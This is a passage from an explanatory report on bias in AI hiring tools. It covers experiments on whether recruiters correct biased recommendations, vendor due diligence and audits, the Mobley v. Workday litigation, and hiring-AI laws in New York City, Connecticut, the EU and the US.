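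Specialists also make mistakes. An impact ratio close to 1 means nearly equal rates, so it is roughly correct to believe that a high ratio means an algorithm is fair. Verheyden and colleagues give this belief as an example of a misunderstanding and say that a high ratio means the opposite.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found a similar gap between confidence and understanding when HR managers used recruiting dashboards with added explanations. Managers with higher AI literacy found the explanations more useful but scored lower on objective understanding of the dashboards. The paper warns that people may overrate their own AI literacy, so the literacy measure may partly reflect overconfidence.

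Once an employer has found the worst-treated group, it still has to find the cause. In another task in the FairAware study, participants were asked which other traits might have influenced the bias. The dashboard had a page for investigating this, but only ten of the 70 participants used it.

### Judging one applicant at a time

In most human review, a recruiter sees a few applicants with the tool's assessment of each and decides whom to take forward, which is quite different from reading a dashboard.

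The largest experiment on how well professionals catch a biased tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 706 from HR and 705 from banking. The HR staff chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, while the bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers in an earlier stage of the study. HR participants earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right.

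A third of the professionals decided without a tool. Another third had advice from a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" tool that used both. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many pluses or minuses each applicant got for gender and nationality.

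Participants followed the generic tool, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a tool's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed whom they favoured. Without a tool, participants favoured women. The fair tool removed that preference, and the generic tool replaced it with a preference for men. The generic tool also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair tool didn't reduce bias by nationality.

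Before participants made their choices, the researchers asked what kind of applicant they preferred. Sixty per cent preferred Germans, and people in each country tended to prefer their compatriots. Those who stated a preference for one gender or nationality tended to act on it, and did so to the same extent whether they used the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool.

The researchers had pointed out the discrimination to these professionals, so the results don't show that they were unable to recognise it. Most would also have earned significantly more by following either tool completely, so rejecting discriminatory advice could cost them money. Recruiters can face similar pressure at work. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests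 conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

The main results show that adding experienced professionals to the process didn't cancel out the tool's bias. These results combine HR staff with bankers, so they can't show whether HR expertise helped a little.

In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people through Prolific for *No Thoughts Just AI*. The participants were not specifically recruiters, and the largest group, 39%, said they had a small amount of experience hiring or managing people.

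Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected him had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates for the better-paid jobs.

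| Advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in response to some of them. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no clear difference.

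The design of Wilson and colleagues' experiment made it easy to follow the tool. Four of the candidates were equally good and participants had to favour one group or the other, so the recommendation could break the tie. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave participants other reasons to choose and probably helps explain why they followed the advice so much less. Wilson and colleagues also hid the study's purpose and showed each participant only one moderately biased list and one severely biased list, too few to reveal a pattern.

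A recruiter may have the same difficulty with her own cases. Suppose a tool prefers the white candidate in 74% of choices between equally qualified people. In ten such choices, it will probably prefer the white candidate seven or eight times. A fair tool would do so at least seven times in about 17% of cases, so the recruiter would have little reason to suspect bias. In 50 choices, the expected number is 37, and a fair tool would reach that number less than once in a thousand times. The employer could then find the bias in its records, but a recruiter is unlikely to remember all 50 choices, and real candidates are seldom equally qualified.

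### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

People sometimes correct part of a bias without recognising it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to check a tool's scores for applicants to two technology jobs. For half the participants, the tool scored applicants with a Turkish background about ten points out of 100 below equally qualified Germans. Most participants had no HR experience.

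When asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased tool said it favoured Germans. But 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased tool said the same about theirs, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report the bias, though the relationship was weak.

Participants could also change the scores. Those using the biased tool closed about four points of the ten-point gap on average, relative to the changes people made to the unbiased tool's scores. Yet the people who changed the scores most were no more likely than others to report a bias. Some probably noticed that an applicant's score was too low for his experience and raised it without connecting the error to his background.

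A recruiter who corrects a score helps that applicant, but the tool goes on underrating others. Even if no recruiter reports a problem, an employer could add up the corrections by group and see, for example, that recruiters keep raising the scores of Turkish applicants.

Experience doesn't necessarily make recruiters more sceptical. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 French professionals who screen job applications. Each read an advert for an HR manager and two résumés, one a much better match for the advert. With no advice, 35.8% ranked the less suitable résumé first, compared with 55.4% when an algorithm recommended it.

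The same bad advice from a human recruitment expert had much less effect, and 40% of the people who received it ranked the weaker résumé first. Yet participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, so asking recruiters whether they trust a tool is a poor way to measure its influence on them.

Among people who received the algorithm's bad advice, those with more recruiting experience were more likely to follow it. That result was exploratory and only just statistically significant, so it's weak evidence that experience does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that experience protects against bad advice. In another experiment, cited by Kaya and Bogers, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality tool, and he compared this to falling asleep at the wheel.

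Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux tested how recruiters respond to bad advice in general, not to discrimination. But a tool that underrates women can put a recruiter in the same position, with the better résumé ranked lower. If recruiters often accept a wrong ranking when applicants' groups aren't at issue, they will probably also accept one caused by bias.

### Searching beyond the tool's list

The most encouraging evidence about HR practitioners comes from real work at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they start searching. They can examine the list or skip it, and can run their own searches either way.

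Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share for men. To assess the tool on its own, they took as many of its top candidates for each job as the recruiter had contacted, about 23 on average.

| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's top candidates | 58,765 | 0.699 |
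| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced group than the tool did, and those who combined the tool with their own searches had the most balanced results. In the combined process, the ratio was 0.791 for people contacted from the tool's list and 0.876 for people the recruiters found in later searches. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the list first improved the recruiters' later searches, though they couldn't establish how.

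Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the choice of jobs may explain much of that apparent improvement. The ratio for the tool's top candidates was 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The tool produces the list before recruiters decide whether to use it, so this gap of about 0.03 probably reflects differences between the jobs. The gap between the two groups of recruiters was only slightly larger, at 0.041.

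Comparing figures from the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the tool's top candidates and 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the list. This is better evidence that recruiters partly corrected the tool.

The recruiters managed this without seeing candidates' names, photographs, birth dates or gender. They may have guessed some candidates' gender from their CVs, but they may also have judged experience differently from the tool. Hiding names affects the comparison between Jobindex and the experiments, because it gave Jobindex's recruiters less opportunity to act on any prejudice of their own. Kaya and Bogers think the tool may have learned its bias from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

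It's also unclear how much of the remaining imbalance was unfair, because the main ratios cover everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified for the job. When Kaya and Bogers looked within job categories, men still had the advantage in 74 of 87. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where women make up nearly two-thirds of the CVs.

Recruiters' individual skill at countering the tool's bias seems to have made little difference. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the gender balance of their choices, perhaps because they all used the same search software. The benefit may come mainly from a process in which people examine many CVs and can look for others.

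### Why the task matters

These results are easier to reconcile given what each person could see and do. Knowing that the local branch turns away people with career breaks helps an HR practitioner decide what to test. But she can't tell from that alone whether a particular applicant's low score is part of a pattern, and it doesn't help her interpret a correlation or an impact ratio.

Recruiters' freedom to search beyond the tool's suggestions also matters. In the American experiment, participants could choose only from five candidates, so those who distrusted the tool could not look for others. Jobindex recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job and could contact people the tool had never suggested. A recruiter who can only approve or reject a shortlist is more like the participants in the experiment, because she cannot consider applicants the tool has already removed.

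The Jobindex result doesn't justify a quick check of a shortlist. The experiments don't justify excluding HR staff from testing either, because a recruiter who misses a bias in individual cases may still know which groups and requirements the test should cover.

### What has been shown to help

The best-supported way to make reviewers' decisions fairer is to give them fairer advice. In the European experiment, which randomly assigned people to tools, the fair tool removed the gender gap in their choices. In the American one, participants given neutral advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. Both results suggest that an employer should fix a biased tool instead of relying on recruiters to correct it, though neither is a reason to drop human review.

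The evidence for training is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious-bias training. The University of Washington reported that bias fell by 13% among people who took the test first, and suggested that companies might include such tests in their training.

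The paper gives less reason for optimism. The effect of task order depended significantly on the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it later was significant. For high-status jobs, the trend was towards choosing more Black and Hispanic candidates. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer of them for low-status jobs. That runs against a stereotype, but it would still disadvantage Asian applicants for those jobs.

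Training recruiters about the tool may work better, but these studies didn't test a full course. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends teaching recruiters how a tool weighs information, what biases it is known to have, and when to override it. This is sensible advice, especially the last part, which professionals in the European study asked for. A warning that a tool discriminates is unlikely to be enough on its own, since participants in that study were warned and followed the tool anyway.

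Giving reviewers more time looks promising, but none of these studies randomly assigned extra time. People who spent longer on the FairAware task did better, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. At Jobindex, when recruiters worked without the tool, the ratio rose from 0.687 for the CVs they viewed to 0.813 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention caused the improvement, and that busy periods may explain some of the variation between months. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm either.

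How results are displayed probably matters, too. Most people in the FairAware study could find the worst-treated group using a page that ranks groups by how badly the software treats them, which is hard to do from individual cases. But the researchers didn't compare that page with a plainer one. They propose adding short quiz questions to the dashboard, such as whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse, so that the software could offer an explanation to anyone who answers wrongly. They haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions. Explanations of individual scores don't guarantee that staff will catch bias, since the European participants already had them and could see the marks for gender and nationality beside each applicant.

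Giving reviewers authority over a tool is the least tested of these remedies. None of the experiments compared reviewers who could suspend a tool with reviewers who could only disagree with it. The interviews suggest authority would matter, because a recruiter who sees her job as carrying out company policy may not challenge a tool the company has chosen. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends setting thresholds in advance for suspending a tool, which would spare a recruiter from arguing the case alone. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the European study, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Participants had complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the tool's, were right.

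An employer could test these ideas on its own staff before the tool affects any real applicant. It could prepare 100 artificial applications, lower the scores of 20 well-qualified women by ten points, and ask recruiters to review them all. Some recruiters, chosen at random, would get more time, and others would get a summary of scores by group. The employer could then count how many of the 20 scores each recruiter corrected and how many accurate scores they changed, and record whether anyone reported that the lowered scores all belonged to women.

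## Buying a tool and answering for its results

An employer that builds its own hiring tool can inspect the training data and retrain the model. Most employers buy their tools, so the vendor holds the training data, but the employer still sets the cut-off and rejects applicants. HR is most likely to get answers about the tool before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale.

### What a buyer can find out

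Suppose the company with the payroll jobs is choosing a résumé screener. Its HR manager can first ask what the model predicts and whose records it learned from. The vendor can't hand over other customers' applicant files, but it can tell her that the model learned from, say, six years of shortlisting decisions at retail chains. A high score would then mean that retail recruiters would probably have shortlisted the person, which may have little to do with payroll. For an LLM screener, she also needs to know which model the product uses and what instructions it receives. Published material may not answer these questions, and for AWS's interview product it doesn't.

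A vendor may refuse to reveal how much weight each feature gets, but it has less reason to withhold the list of features. The HR manager can compare the list with her job analysis and ask the vendor to switch off any feature the analysis doesn't support, such as employment gaps. If she can't get a list, she can submit pairs of artificial applications that differ only in a career break and compare the scores. The product's terms of use may forbid this, so the contract should give her the right to test.

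If the vendor says it has validated the tool, the buyer should ask for the study. A good correlation between the tool's scores and performance among 2,000 call-centre staff is weak evidence that the tool works for people who check payslips. The buyer also needs to know how many people were in the study, how the vendor measured their performance, and whether it tested the version now on sale. If the vendor reports results by group, it should also give the number of applicants, the type of job and the cut-off.

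The vendor may later replace the model for every customer at once. A contract can require a month's notice, a trial in which the old and new versions score the same applicants, and a version number stored with every score. Such records could help an employer respond to a subpoena. According to SHRM's report on its June 2026 annual conference, Dave Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which advises employers on hiring tests, warned that an employer facing a subpoena may have to explain an applicant's score, and that calling the method the vendor's "secret sauce" won't protect it.

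Interviews suggest that buyers often know how a tool fits into their hiring but not whether its scores are right. HR staff at MultiCo, the multinational that used games to select trainees, doubted the vendor's video scores and didn't use them, but when the algorithm's results differed from their own assessors' judgments, they couldn't tell which were wrong.

MultiCo was better placed than most buyers to understand the tool, since it had an AI team and had supplied data on its own employees to train it. Someone who buys a finished product will usually know less about it. A recruiter who has always let software suggest the search terms, like the newcomer Li and colleagues interviewed, may not notice which terms are missing.

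### One audit, many employers

A vendor may offer an audit of its tool instead of answering these questions. Suppose the audit combines the payroll applicants with those of another customer, a large retailer.

| Employer | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3,200 of 8,000 (40%) | 3,200 of 8,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Payroll employer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 0.70 |
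| Both together | 3,320 of 8,400 (39.5%) | 3,242 of 8,200 (39.5%) | 1.00 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise an impact ratio of 1.00, because the retailer's 16,000 applicants far outnumber the other company's 600. Results for payroll jobs alone would be more useful, but they might not apply to another employer, which may interview the top half of its applicants instead of the top fifth, or recruit mostly from one local college. The audit also doesn't show whether high scorers make fewer mistakes on payslips.

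Pooled results have the advantage of a larger sample. A company too small to validate a tool alone can ask for results from customers with similar jobs and cut-offs, check that the test's content matches its own job analysis, and look for large discrepancies in its own figures. Schmidt told the SHRM panel that a vendor's validation is only a foundation and "doesn't absolve you of your responsibility" to show that the tool works for your own jobs. His firm sells this kind of work, but he is right that a vendor's evidence can't cover conditions the vendor never tested.

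### A shortlist is already a selection

Having a person make the final choice does not necessarily protect an employer from discrimination claims, though some employers assume it does. Niloy Ray, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler, told the same panel that an employer that interviews only the top 20% of a ranking has already made a selection. According to SHRM, he said that what matters under the law is who was left behind, not who was chosen.

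Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software's top 100 includes 75 men and 25 women. A manager reads all 100 applications carefully and hires six men and two women, which is 8% of each group. Even so, 2% of the men who applied got a job and only 1% of the women did. The whole gap arose when the employer set aside the other 400 applications, which the manager never saw.

Ray's point also weakens the vendors' defence that they don't hire anyone. Their customers can say that the software only ranks applicants, and if a court accepted both arguments, nobody would be responsible for the 400.

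### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known case on whether a vendor must answer for such rejections is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Workday sells HR software, including tools that compare applicants with jobs. Mobley alleges that its screening discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. He says that employers using the tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). He sued Workday, not those employers. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

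The first question in the dispute was whether federal discrimination law covers a software vendor. The court dismissed Mobley's original complaint but allowed him to amend it. Workday then argued that it only screened job seekers and didn't procure them for employers, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) recounts. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that Workday could count as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of employers.

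In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the agent theory alone. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to its software a traditional job of employers, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. She rejected other claims, and the headnotes to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* record that Mobley had failed to allege that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. That left claims of adverse impact, which don't require intent.

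On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would break the law. The 2024 order therefore established that a vendor can be an agent, but not that Workday was one. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" and uses "not much, carry on" to sum up a March 2026 order in the same case.

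In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim. A collective action lets people with similar claims sue together, but each person has to opt in, and more than 15,000 have done so. Mobley later added three plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the expanded complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let the California claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so a vendor can be liable without anyone first showing that its customer is.

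One plaintiff's disability claim also survived. HR Dive reports that it concerns asthma and a history of cancer, and she alleges that hiring software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's race claim and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so Lin did not rule on their merits. Workday told HR Dive that the claims were false and that customers keep full control of their hiring. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring adverse-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

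Workday moved on 10 November 2026 to break up the age collective and, in a separate filing, opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of people in the collective. It also says the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to bring their age claims separately.

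Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it may look, because most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without software. To find out whether a feature hurt older people, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data handed over in the case don't include it.

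The argument about configuration is stronger. If each buyer configures the features differently, one overall bias test can't establish how they work for any particular buyer.

### Who holds the evidence

An earlier ruling in the case showed how hard it can be to gather the necessary data. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said publicly in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that this didn't waive the privilege. Customers who read such a fact sheet learn that the vendor tests for bias, but don't see the results.

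Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the subpoenaed outside organisations took the opposite view and told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Because Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, she did order it to produce reports on its own workforce, of a kind the EEOC has since voted to stop requiring.

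The ruling concerned what one side in a lawsuit must give the other, so it doesn't prevent a buyer from bargaining for test results. But Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing to preserve the privilege, and a vendor that follows this advice may be reluctant to show anyone the results. A buyer can ask for a separate test, run for customers' use, and for the right to export every applicant's score and outcome, including those of rejected applicants. The buyer can add applicants' ages and other traits if it has collected them.

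A judgment against Workday would not clear the employers that used its tools. A contract might require the vendor to pay the employer's legal costs, but it can't transfer the employer's duty not to discriminate. The vendor is best able to explain and fix the model, while the employer knows the job, chooses the cut-off and can stop using the tool. Each needs to give the other enough information to do its part.

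### What the law requires

The rules differ mainly in whether they require a test before use, require employers to inform applicants, or leave applicants to sue afterwards.

| Law | Before use | During use | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit and notice to candidates | New audit every year | Enforcement began July 2023 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notice to applicants, no audit | AI is no defence against a discrimination complaint | Defence rule October 2026, notices October 2027 |
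| EU AI Act | Vendor's checks and documentation | Human oversight and monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| US federal discrimination law | No required audit | Liability for discrimination | Already in force |

In New York City, an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The employer must also tell candidates which qualifications the tool assesses and that they can request an alternative process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. The audit does not have to cover age, so an employer could publish a reassuring summary for a tool that rejects older applicants in the way Mobley alleges.

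The city's law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors may therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit. Connecticut's definition is wider and, as quoted by Proskauer, covers any output that is a "substantial factor used to make or materially influence" an employment decision.

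Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 in May 2026. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* explains that the act requires disclosure but not risk assessments, and that its employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. For violations up to the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give the employer 60 days to fix them, according to Shipman & Goodwin's *AI Bill Passes General Assembly*. Under a separate rule, an employer facing a discrimination complaint can't use AI as a defence. Mills adds that the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives employers a reason to test even though the act doesn't require it.

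The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has required notice when employers use AI and prohibited discriminatory uses of it in employment decisions.

The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires vendors to examine their training data for bias, document the system and give customers instructions for using it. Employers must monitor the tool, tell applicants about it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European discrimination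 law still applies in the meantime.

US federal enforcement has changed more than the law itself. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory of disparate impact. Only a year before that order, the EEOC had supported Mobley, whose case now rests on this theory. In announcing its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Justice Department said that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose.

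A group of former EEOC leaders replied that this contradicts the statute and Supreme Court decisions. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case, including their warning that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without validating them against the job. The law firm points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts, and that applicants can still sue. State agencies can also enforce their own laws.

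The administration says it wants businesses to hire based on performance and gives aptitude tests as an example of an acceptable practice. But an employer can't assume that an unvalidated résumé screener measures performance. Amazon's abandoned tool reportedly gave almost random results.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, but the change would not take effect until January 2027. Ogletree noted in its review of the agency's agenda that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule.

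### Whether audits become a formality

Critics of audit laws fear that employers will buy a certificate, post it online and carry on as before. New York City's experience gives this fear considerable support. The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require evidence that the scores predict performance. The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

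In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

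The city agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the quality of audits and the independence of auditors. One company may have had several of these. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the comparison doesn't show how many others ignored the law.

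The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check annual audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement therefore still depends on complaints, which is one of the main reasons for doubting that the law works.

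Supporters of audits can answer that weak enforcement is a reason to enforce the law better, not to abandon audits. The comptroller could find the 17 problems only because companies had to publish their results, whereas Mobley's lawyers could not get Workday's tests. A yearly audit can also force an employer to collect data it would otherwise neglect, and it gives HR a reason to demand answers from the vendor.

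The critics have the stronger case on New York's record up to mid-2025, but their evidence is about a narrow audit that few people checked. An employer would get more from an audit that used data from its own applicants, included age, and committed the employer in advance to investigate or suspend the tool if the results were poor. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets even the existing rules.

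Neither side has shown whether the audits have changed who gets hired. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, but a study of employees could easily miss the people the tools rejected.
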